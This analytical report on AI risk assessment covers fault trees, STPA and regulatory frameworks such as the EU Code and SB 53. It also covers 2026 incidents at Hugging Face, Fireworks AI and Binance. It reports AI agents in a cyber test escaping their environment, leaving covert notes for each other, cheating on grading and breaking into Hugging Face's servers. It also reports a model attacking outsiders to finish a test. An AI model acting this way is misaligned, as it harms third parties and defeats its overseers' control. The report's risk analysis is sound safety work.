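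But if no open-weight model is as capable, preventing theft removes the whole risk. In the case with the strongest links, that is a reduction of 5.4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 when a substitute may exist. The example counts only one kind of attack, though, and attackers could use a stolen model in many others.

If theft depends on the flaw, halving the chance of the flaw also lowers the chance of theft, from 10 to 6 percent. However, the most effective safeguard may be one that somebody other than the AI developer has to adopt, because the developer controls the security of its own weights but not how quickly hospitals install patches or how many hostile groups exist.

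### When one theft leads to another

A simple formula gives the size of a feedback loop. Suppose each theft leads on average to r more thefts, because the thief uses the stolen model to find new ways in. One initial theft leads to r further thefts, these lead to r², and so on. For r below 1, the average total is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

If r is 0.5, one theft leads to a total of two, including the first, and if r is 0.9, the total is ten. Safeguards that lower r by the same amount prevent more thefts when r is close to 1. Reducing r from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total from ten to five, while reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 only lowers the total from 1.25 to 1.11. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and the thefts continue until something else stops them, such as a lack of targets.

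Few companies have frontier weights worth stealing, so a long chain of weight thefts is unlikely. Attackers who steal access to models have far more potential targets. The attackers who sent instructions to Symantec's decoy in 2026 wanted the hijacked model to look for new targets. If some of those targets also run AI models, attackers could use each hijacked model to find more models to hijack.

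r can also change over time, falling as defenders repair the easiest flaws. Developers can use their own models to find weaknesses before a thief does. A formula with a constant r is more useful for seeing how sensitive the total is to r than for predicting the number of thefts.

### Attackers who adapt

Fault trees work best for parts that break at random, such as pumps. They are less suited to attackers, who may read the safety report and cause a failure where the engineers least expect one.

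This is a problem for a common formula in security planning, which multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence to estimate risk. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US disaster agency, describes this approach as widely used. For terrorism, the three factors are usually the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the losses if it does. Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula leaves out correlations between the factors, gives risks that do not add up properly, and cannot show how best to divide a defence budget. Cox also considered the three numbers subjective and ambiguous.

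*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) points out that correlations can even reverse a ranking of risks. Suppose two companies each have one exposed server and one secure server, and an attacker picks a server at random. The first company's servers hold data worth $10 million on average, and the second's hold $8 million. The formula multiplies each average by a 50 percent vulnerability, giving expected losses of $5 million for the first company and $4 million for the second, so the first ranks as the greater risk. But if the first company keeps all its valuable data on the secure server and the second keeps all of it on the exposed one, the true expected losses are zero for the first and $8 million for the second.

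The likelihood of an attack is also hard to estimate because attackers respond to defences. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking chooses the third, because the defender is probably prepared for the top two and the bottom two are unlikely to work. The two attacks that the defender thought most likely therefore have no chance of happening.

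The defender can make the wrong choice even if the ranking stays secret. In another example, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one attack and reduce its deaths to 100,000, or split the budget and reduce the deaths from either attack to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so under a conventional analysis the defender should concentrate on B.

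But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40 percent chance that it will not, and the attacker would then switch to A. Defending only against B now saves an expected 540,000 lives, while dividing the budget saves 576,000. If the attacker can learn nothing useful, concentrating on B remains the better plan. The right defence depends on what the attacker can discover, which the defender may not know.

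Ezell, who had defended the formula with several colleagues, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that such toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Their logic is right, but Ezell's second point still matters because a method that is better in principle can fail if nobody can supply the information it needs.

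Game-theoretic models are one response to the problem. In the two-level models that Cox recommends, the defender predicts the attacker's best reply to each possible defence, then chooses the defence for which that reply does the least harm. For AI, such a model would include the possibility that thieves who can no longer reach a developer's servers start distilling its AI model through customer accounts. It would also treat the group in the worked example as a decision-maker, not as an event with a fixed 20 percent chance.

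If the defender does not know what the attacker can learn, Brown and Cox suggest choosing the plan with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. In their example, that means dividing the budget. If the attacker can research both attacks in advance and prefers A when both would work, defending B alone leaves an expected loss of 342,000 lives. With a divided budget, the expected loss is at most 144,000 lives in every situation they consider.

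Game-theoretic models need assumptions about attackers' goals, and these assumptions can be wrong. Someone modelling a ransom gang could assume it wants money. The right assumption is less clear for an AI system such as Mythos 5, which attacked strangers to complete a test.

### Failures that no tree lists

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued more generally against trying to list failures in advance. As Chin summarises it, highly complex and tightly coupled systems are prone to "normal accidents", in which small failures interact in unforeseen ways and lead to catastrophe. In a tightly coupled system, a problem in one part quickly affects others and leaves people little time to step in.

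In an example from Thapa and colleagues, an electricity grid operator uses an AI assistant that draws on manuals and incident records, and an attacker corrupts one of these sources. The assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a hurried employee accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The action strains neighbouring systems, while other software reuses the same false information, which delays the repair. An analyst could put the corrupted source and the hurried employee on a fault tree, but would have to foresee how they would interact.

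Risks are harder to predict in systems with many AI agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) studies emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of components and cannot be deduced from any one of them. In one scenario, AI agents that trade electricity start to copy each other, which makes prices unstable even though no agent has malfunctioned.

Fault trees remain useful despite Perrow's argument, because closing a known route to harm is still worthwhile. But a tree's total covers only the routes that its builders thought of, so a low figure is weak evidence of safety. Perrow's argument also supports looser coupling as a safeguard, because it can contain failures that nobody predicted. Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting an AI system's permissions and connections, requiring human approval for important actions, and keeping a way to reverse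 them.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous interactions before they occur. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that STPA treats accidents as a problem of control rather than failure. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a loss can occur even when every part works properly, if the surrounding conditions make a normal action unsafe.

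*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four steps. Analysts first identify the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each process, including people, teams, computer programs and AI agents. Next they ask how each control action could become unsafe, and finally they work out scenarios where this would happen.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. One control action for an AI developer is revoking a key that gives access to a model.

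| How the action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | A stolen key stays active |
| Taking it causes harm | The developer blocks a hospital's security team while the team is using the model to repair a flaw |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The developer withdraws the key after the thief has collected enough answers to train another model |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The developer restores a blocked account while the thief still has the password |

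Anthropic's April 2026 incident with contractors resembles an action that comes too late, since the unauthorised route had been open for weeks. A fault tree would probably include the flaw that allowed access. An STPA analysis would also cover the missing feedback, since the company learned of the problem from an outside tip. Timing is especially difficult with AI systems because they can act much faster than the people who supervise them.

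STPA produces scenarios without probabilities, so an analyst who wants to compare their likelihood still needs a fault tree, an event tree or a Bayesian network. The method works best for processes that somebody controls. A developer can map its own staff, servers and models in detail, but it can only guess how a criminal group makes decisions.

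## Which real incidents show sources acting together?

Three incidents in the second half of 2026 combined sources of risk in different ways. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In October, intruders reached data belonging to customers of Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies. The intruders probably wanted access to models. On 29 October, thieves hijacked an AI tool belonging to the exchange Binance and stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the company.

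### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The intrusion grew out of a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents have to exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test on isolated virtual computers. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity so it could measure the models' full ability. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model took part in the intrusion. The research model, which OpenAI never planned to release, carried out most of it.

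OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it give this sequence:

- In May, during training, agents that should have worked separately began leaving notes for each other in an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed at about that time.
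- On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI withdrew the agents' credentials (passwords and digital keys), rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July.
- On 8 July agents found new ways to exchange messages and go online.
- On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents.
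- Between 11 and 13 July agents combined these credentials with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- On 16 July Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it.
- On 19 July a new alarm led OpenAI to its own agents. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July.

The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to its summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seem to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models users download.

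The agents also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online, and used it as a base for the attack. OpenAI (2026) found that they had also used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services.

### How far did people intend it?

The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. They inferred that the site might hold the test's answers and set out to take them. As in the UK AISI test that month, they treated an outside organisation as a means of finishing a task.

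Some agents recognised the problem. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most already had the right answer through an easier form of cheating, but wrongly believed that the grading software also checked how they had found it.

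People nevertheless created the conditions for the attack. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and then gave it tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. In June, staff also let a run continue after an alarm.

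Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but that does not settle who is responsible. Security expert Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under US computer-crime law, and compared the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. He also suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

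### Which sources did the intrusion need?

In the EU Code's terms, the intrusion combined a capability (offensive cyber skill), propensities (harmful use of that skill and collusion with other AI systems) and affordances (disabled safeguards and a route to the internet). It also depended on weaknesses at Hugging Face. No hostile person was involved, and no model was stolen, since OpenAI was running its own.

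Closing any single route out of OpenAI's test environment would probably not have prevented the attack. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about in the first week of July, and the agents found others a day after testing resumed. The agents also may not have needed the leaked credentials they used to upload files to Hugging Face. They could perhaps have opened their own account, as Claude Mythos 5 did on GitHub.

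The flaws in Hugging Face's software would have been harder to replace. Without them, the agents could still have misused the 14 users' accounts but would have needed another way into the company's servers. The models' tendency to cheat had no substitute, because nobody else was trying to get in.

The shared message board mainly multiplied the effect of the other sources. Agents used it to share their discoveries with all the others and to divide the work. OpenAI thinks this let them do far more than any one agent could have done. The board also let agents build on earlier intrusions. On 19 July, agents based on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's systems.

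OpenAI has tested two of the missing safeguards since the incident. It found that giving models the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also concluded that its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

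The second result needs some caution because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitoring. The monitoring may work less well on unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. An alert also has to lead to action, and on 27 June the alarm worked but the run continued. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### The Chinese model that helped the investigation

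Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI software that sorts security warnings. Its staff then tried to analyse the record of the attack with leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because the record was full of attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

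The company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that The Stack describes as developed in China. It ran the model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the record from leaving the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. GLM-5.2 helped reconstruct the attack and identify which credentials the agents had touched, so staff knew which ones to replace. OpenAI's first statement credits open models with helping to contain the attack too, but Hugging Face mentions GLM-5.2 only for the analysis.

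If GLM-5.2 had not existed, Hugging Face would probably still have stopped the agents, because it had detected them before it used the model. It could have tried another open-weight model or worked more slowly by hand. But the episode complicates the usual view of open-weight models as a source of risk. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.AI, is one of the six companies that US agencies accused in September of distilling American models. American companies' safeguards, meanwhile, had hindered Hugging Face when an American company's model attacked it. Hugging Face has an interest in defending open-weight models, since its business depends on people sharing models openly, but it also wrote that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI has since given it access to a programme that lets trusted defenders use its models for security work.

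The main accounts of the intrusion come from the two companies involved. OpenAI first said that its own security team had discovered the activity. The technical report later showed that the discovery came three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and that staff had seen related behaviour in May and June. The independent organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the earlier warnings.

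### The Fireworks AI breach

Fireworks AI helps companies run and customise AI models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that it has more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks handles customers' data and holds keys to some of their systems, so an attacker who breaks into Fireworks can then break into a customer's systems, even if that customer has made no security mistakes.

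On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It began notifying customers the next day, and at first found no sign that the intruders had reached customers' models or datasets. On 23 October criminals attacked a cloud supplier that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later they used the supplier to enter those machines and run their own program. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that Fireworks detected the second intrusion the same day and has seen no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

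On 9 November Fireworks disclosed that the intruders had reached invoices and account balances, some customers' secret keys, parts of datasets, and some model weights. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, calls the weights "incomplete", while 杨 calls them "unfinished". An incomplete copy may be useless, because a model needs nearly all its weights to run. A complete copy of a model still in training can run, although it may perform worse than the final version.

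Neither description suggests the theft of a frontier model. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* describes Fireworks as a company that helps developers use open models, so many of its customers' models are probably customised versions of models that anyone can download. A thief would gain the customisation, which may reveal something about a customer's business, but little general capability beyond what the open models already provide.

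Three of Fireworks' customers had incidents of their own, which David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, compares:

- Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. An intruder entered it with Fireworks' valid credentials and read drivers' licence data, and Uber's alarms did not go off. Notices in three US states show at least 7,870 people affected.
- The workplace software company Notion found that the exposed data included conversations with its AI assistant. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, puts the share of affected workspaces at under 1 percent.
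- Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its AI agents' work. Those records contained other credentials, which led to a tampered version of a programming extension in Cursor's marketplace.

In the Cursor case, each break-in was a risk source for the next. If programmers installed the tampered extension, their employers could have been broken into next. The Notion case is harder to reconcile with Fireworks' statement that it had no evidence of leaked prompts or answers from its model-running service. Both can be true if the conversations were in a stored dataset rather than live traffic.

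### The link to resold model access

Fireworks blames a financially motivated group and thinks the attack was part of LLMjacking, the theft and resale of access to models. This is plausible, since Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen credentials and victims with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The charges can reach $100,000 in one day, according to 林's summary of the research.

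The attack required a motivated actor and a weakness at Fireworks or its supplier. The attackers did not need a capable model, since criminals have long used stolen credentials and insecure suppliers. AI mattered mainly because it gave the access resale value. Without a market for that access, the group might have left Fireworks alone, although Uber's and Notion's data could have attracted other thieves.

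A secure cloud supplier would probably have prevented only the second intrusion. Secure credentials at Fireworks would have prevented the first, but the group might still have carried out the second through the supplier. It is unclear whether the group needed anything from the first intrusion to carry out the second.

Fireworks' customers could have limited the harm even without preventing either intrusion. David recommends that companies send suppliers as little data as possible, restrict what each key can access and practise cutting off a supplier quickly. These measures would have been most useful at Cursor, where one key gave access to records that contained more credentials.

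### The Binance theft

Thieves began preparing in June to steal from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). They widened their access in September and October until they reached the systems of the engineers who develop Binance's wallets, the software that controls customers' funds. On 29 October they moved the money out within minutes.

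Binance's own investigation found that the theft involved a sham job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). The interview and the developer tool gave the thieves a way onto employees' computers. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto* (Betz, 2026) reports that a compromised employee computer and the AI tool together enabled the theft.

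The FBI attributed the Binance theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking operation, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The theft was worth roughly three times the record total of about $2 billion in digital assets that North Korean hackers stole in 2025.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the victim's AI tool was the only new element in the hack and that the other steps needed no AI.

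An earlier theft supports the first half of this argument. In 2025, North Korean hackers took $1.46 billion from another exchange, Bybit. According to the FBI's account in Fortune (2026), they compromised the laptop of a software developer at a supplier, stole the developer's credentials and drained the exchange. The plan resembles the one at Binance, except that it didn't involve the AI tool. Sham job interviews are also a well-known technique.

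The Bybit case makes it likely that the thieves would have tried to rob Binance even if the company had no internal AI tool. It does not show they would have succeeded or taken as much. Binance may have been better protected than Bybit, and the AI tool may have provided access that no employee's computer had. Segal's argument also covers only the steps that became public. The thieves could have used AI to write their messages or code, as many attackers now do, without leaving any trace of it.

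The theft required a determined actor. Few criminal groups would spend more than four months preparing one theft, and a state can protect its hackers from arrest. The sham interview was probably replaceable, because such a patient group could have tried another employee or another approach. Access to the wallet engineers' systems seems to have been essential. Tighter limits on those systems, such as a rule that neither an AI tool nor a single employee can help move large sums, would have protected the funds however the thieves got in.

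Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) puts the loss at $6.34 billion and quotes co-chief executive Richard Teng as saying the company has replenished 98 percent of the affected assets. Replenishing customers' assets moves the loss to Binance but does not recover the money from the thieves. Binance also has a reason to describe the attack as patient and sophisticated, since customers may forgive a company more easily for falling to such an attack than for being careless.

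### Comparing the incidents

| | Hugging Face | Fireworks AI | Binance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | OpenAI's models during a test | A criminal group | North Korean hackers, according to the FBI |
| Intent | No human intent to attack; the agents sought test answers | Money, probably from reselling access to models | Money |
| Weaknesses used | Unknown software flaws, leaked credentials | Misused credentials, a cloud supplier's security | Employees' trust, a tampered developer tool, an internal AI tool |
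| Role of AI | Attacker, and later an aid to the investigators | Mainly the target | The victim's own tool, which the thieves hijacked |
| Scale of harm | 41 servers, four code repositories, five customer datasets | Data from a limited number of accounts, including at least 7,870 people through Uber | About $6.3 billion |

The harm was greatest where the attackers' use of AI seems to have mattered least. Only the Hugging Face intrusion clearly depended on the abilities of a very advanced model, which makes it the closest of the three to a systemic risk under the AI Act. Its harm stayed small partly because the agents were only trying to get test answers. Someone with the same access and a hostile aim could have tried to tamper with models that other developers download. The Binance thieves did have a hostile aim, but they needed months of work to get in.

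OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. An actor like the Binance thieves could then use agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. Together they could do more harm than the two would separately, because skilled hackers would choose better targets than agents looking for test answers, and the agents could search for weaknesses at many companies at once.

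Credentials played a part in all three incidents. Counts of software vulnerabilities don't include them, and patching doesn't disable a stolen credential. An assessor who measures the weakness of the surroundings only by unpatched flaws would therefore miss one of the most common ways attackers get in. Suppliers and outside software also recur, as with the cloud company that hosted Fireworks' machines and the developer tool at Binance.

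Three cases cannot show how often such combinations occur. The companies published accounts of them because the attacks were serious, so attacks that failed or that nobody noticed are missing from this record. None of the three involved a stolen frontier model, so they include no example of large-scale harm from such a theft.

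## How do assessment frameworks use risk sources?

Companies that sign the EU Code must look for dangerous combinations of risk sources before they release a model. Cyber offence is a useful example of how the Code's steps work, because it can involve model theft, software flaws and hostile actors at once.

### Cyber offence, from list to decision

Suppose a company is about to release a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, it first lists risks that could be systemic, examines their nature and sources, and decides which of them are systemic. The company doesn't make this decision for cyber offence, because it is one of the four specified risks that every signatory must include. The European Commission text describes this as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them possible for less skilled people.

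Under Measure 2.2, the company then writes risk scenarios. For example, one scenario could describe a ransomware gang that uses the model through paid accounts. Another could describe a thief who copies the model's weights, trains the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and uses it to attack hospitals that have the same software vulnerability.

Next the company gathers evidence from outside sources, such as incident records, expert interviews and studies of rival models, and from testing its own model. The testers have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could, so they need to test more thoroughly when the scenario involves a skilled criminal group than when it involves a lone beginner.

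Measure 3.3 covers modelling, which the Code defines as specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. A fault tree or an event tree would do this. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of probability and severity, which can be a range of numbers or a single word such as "moderate".

The company compares the result with criteria it has set itself (Measure 4.1). For cyber offence, these must include measurable risk tiers defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The company must also leave a safety margin for changes in the risk sources, errors in the assessment and safeguards that fail. Suppose a tier begins when a model can break into a test network in half of its attempts. A company whose model succeeds in 40 percent of attempts might treat the tier as reached, since better tools could soon raise the success rate.

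Finally, Measure 4.2 allows the company to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict, withhold or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company decides this itself, but it must explain its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

### Where combinations can drop out

A company could complete every step and still overlook the combination of a stolen model, a shared flaw and a willing attacker.

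| Step | How the combination can be lost |
|---|---|
| Identification (2.1) | Cyber offence is on the list automatically, so nobody analyses its sources |
| Scenarios (2.2) | The company imagines dishonest customers but no thieves |
| Testing (3.2) | Tests show what the model can do, but not how many hospitals have unpatched software |
| Estimation (3.4) | The word "moderate" hides which sources produced the estimate |
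| Acceptance (4.1) | A stolen model stays in the same capability tier |
| Updates after release (7.6) | A new flaw in widely used software changes the risk but not the model |

The gap in the first row arises because Measure 2.1 places the analysis of sources in the process for deciding whether a risk is systemic, and cyber offence does not have to go through that process. Read strictly, the Code therefore never requires a separate analysis of the sources of cyber offence risk. However, the Code also states that companies should interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A company would struggle to defend relying on the strict reading, but an outsider might not notice, because companies need to publish only summaries of their reports.

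Scenarios are the best place to consider risk sources together, because a scenario can describe how they combine. But Measure 2.2 lets the company decide how many scenarios to develop and how detailed to make them, and it doesn't require any of them to combine several sources.

After release, a company must update its report to the AI Office if it has reason to think its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. Most of the Code's examples concern the model itself, such as new tools or abilities, or incidents with the same or a similar model. They don't include the discovery of a software vulnerability like Log4Shell. The company can fill this gap itself, because it must name in its report the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would fail. For instance, it could write that its conclusion assumes nobody has stolen the weights and most hospitals patch their software within three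 months.

Measure 4.1 also requires the company to judge its "overall systemic risk", which could include combinations of risks. A stolen model might help with both cyberattacks and biological weapons, so two risks that look acceptable separately could be too high together. The Code does not explain how to combine them.

### The security duties and their exemption

Commitment 6 deals with theft separately. Each company sets a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects.

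The Code defines the first group as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for attacks but no access to the target. This definition closely follows RAND's description of its third category of attackers, OC3. State hackers count only if the company expects them, although a company with one of the world's best models could hardly claim not to expect them.

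The definition could also become harder to meet without any change in its wording, because it describes an attacker in terms of people, time and money, and AI lets attackers do more with all three. OpenAI's agents needed only hours to gain wide access to Hugging Face's servers. A million euros would buy far more attacking work today than in 2025, when the experts wrote the definition.

"Insiders" include senior managers, spies who have taken jobs at the company, and AI models that copy their own weights. This definition is broader than the one in Anthropic's 2025 security standard, which excluded sophisticated insiders. An appendix lists the protections: a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, limits on how fast data can leave, background checks, and isolated environments for models. A company may replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same objective.

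A model is exempt from all of these requirements if anyone can download a more capable one. This exemption applies the argument from free substitutes and lets companies concentrate their protection on the models that matter most.

Applying the exemption is harder because it does not specify which capabilities count. A model may be worse than Kimi K3 at most tasks but better at breaking into computers, and a thief planning cyberattacks would want it for that reason. A cautious company would compare the two models separately for each risk.

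If Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's outputs, as US agencies allege, then distilling one company's model helped exempt other companies' weaker models from the duty to guard against theft. The exemption also depends only on the model, not on what else is stored with it. Servers that hold an exempt model may also hold customers' keys and data, which the theft at Fireworks AI showed are valuable to thieves.

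### Should capabilities define the tiers?

For the specified risks, the Code requires tiers based on capabilities. Companies may choose to add propensities, risk estimates or other measures.

Capabilities have several advantages as a basis for assessing risk. A developer can test them before release, but can only guess how many criminals would like to use its model. It can also influence capabilities by removing dangerous material from the training data or by choosing not to build a stronger model. Checking the results does not require secret intelligence about hostile groups. A company will also find it harder to explain away a threshold it set in advance than a broad judgement about risk, especially when a profitable release depends on the outcome.

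But the same capability can carry very different risks. In UK AISI's simulated tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders far more often than its successor Mythos 5.1, although the newer model is unlikely to be worse at hacking. A framework based only on hacking skill would therefore put both models in the same tier, even if the difference in behaviour held outside tests. Theft can also raise the risk without adding any skill, since it can remove the safeguards.

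How widely a model is used also matters. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025), a study for the European Commission, points to risks, such as bias, that become relevant when many people use a model, whether or not it is among the most advanced. It proposes counting the people who interact directly with a model and using that number alongside capabilities and training compute when deciding whether the model poses systemic risks. The number is less informative for cyber offence, because a gang with many AI agents can do more damage than a far larger group of honest users.

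The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Capability tiers are useful for deciding when to examine a risk closely, but they are a poor basis for the final judgement, which also depends on who can access the model, how well targets are defended and what the model tends to do. The Code permits companies to use tiers alongside these other factors, but a company can satisfy the text on tiers with capability tiers alone.

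### If-then thresholds at the companies

Leading developers used capability thresholds before the Code existed. Their frameworks require the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of ability.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and build working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical ones.

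These thresholds depend both on the model's ability and on how well the people who run a target defend it, so a model could fall back below a threshold after defenders improve their systems. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This provision relies on the argument from substitutes and has the same weakness as the Code's exemption, because one careless developer can lower the standard for others.

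Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework bases its recommended protection against theft on a model's capabilities. If a model could substantially help with high-impact cyberattacks, the framework recommends protecting its weights at about RAND's Security Level 2, which should stop professionals who make opportunistic attacks. The non-state attackers in the EU Code are one category stronger than these professionals.

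Anthropic has moved away from strict if-then rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who objects that version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were under control. Calvin also complains that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

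A fixed threshold cannot cover every combination of risk sources, so it can help to let a company weigh all the evidence when someone finds a new flaw or steals a model. But this discretion also lets the company rationalize a release, which the if-then rule was meant to prevent.

### Environment, threat source and capability

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025, treats each risk from the start as a combination of three factors: the environment where people deploy the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. The threat source can be a hostile person, a tendency of the model itself or a mistake in operation.

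In the hospital attack, the environment includes the unpatched software, the threat source is the gang, and the enabling capability is the model's skill at exploiting flaws. An assessor who identifies all three has already described an AND combination. The same scheme fits Mythos 5's attack on the GitHub project, where the model is the threat source and the environment includes an internet connection.

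The framework also sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark intolerable risk. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. When the laboratory tested leading models in 2025, none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. The laboratory's February 2026 update used more complex cyber scenarios.

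In practice, assessments do not give the three dimensions equal attention. The laboratory's experiments mostly measure what models do in prepared tasks, which provides good evidence about capability, some about the model's tendencies and very little about real criminals or hospitals. Theft is also easy to miss. An assessor who considers only the planned deployment will leave out both the thief, who is a new threat source, and the thief's computers, which are a new environment.

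### US guidance and California's law

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) is voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, released as a second draft in January 2025. It recommends that developers identify which actors might misuse a model and for which tasks, and it includes managing the risk of model theft as one of its seven objectives. This links theft to intent more directly than the Code does, because the value of protecting a model depends on what a thief could do with it. The guidance covers only deliberate misuse, so it excludes attacks that a model starts by itself, as in UK AISI's test.

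California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

Unusually in its treatment of intent, the definition includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a gang closely directed a model to shut down hospitals, the attack would not meet that part of the definition, although the EU Code would treat it as a central case of cyber offence. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 exceeded the financial limit, but people directed it.

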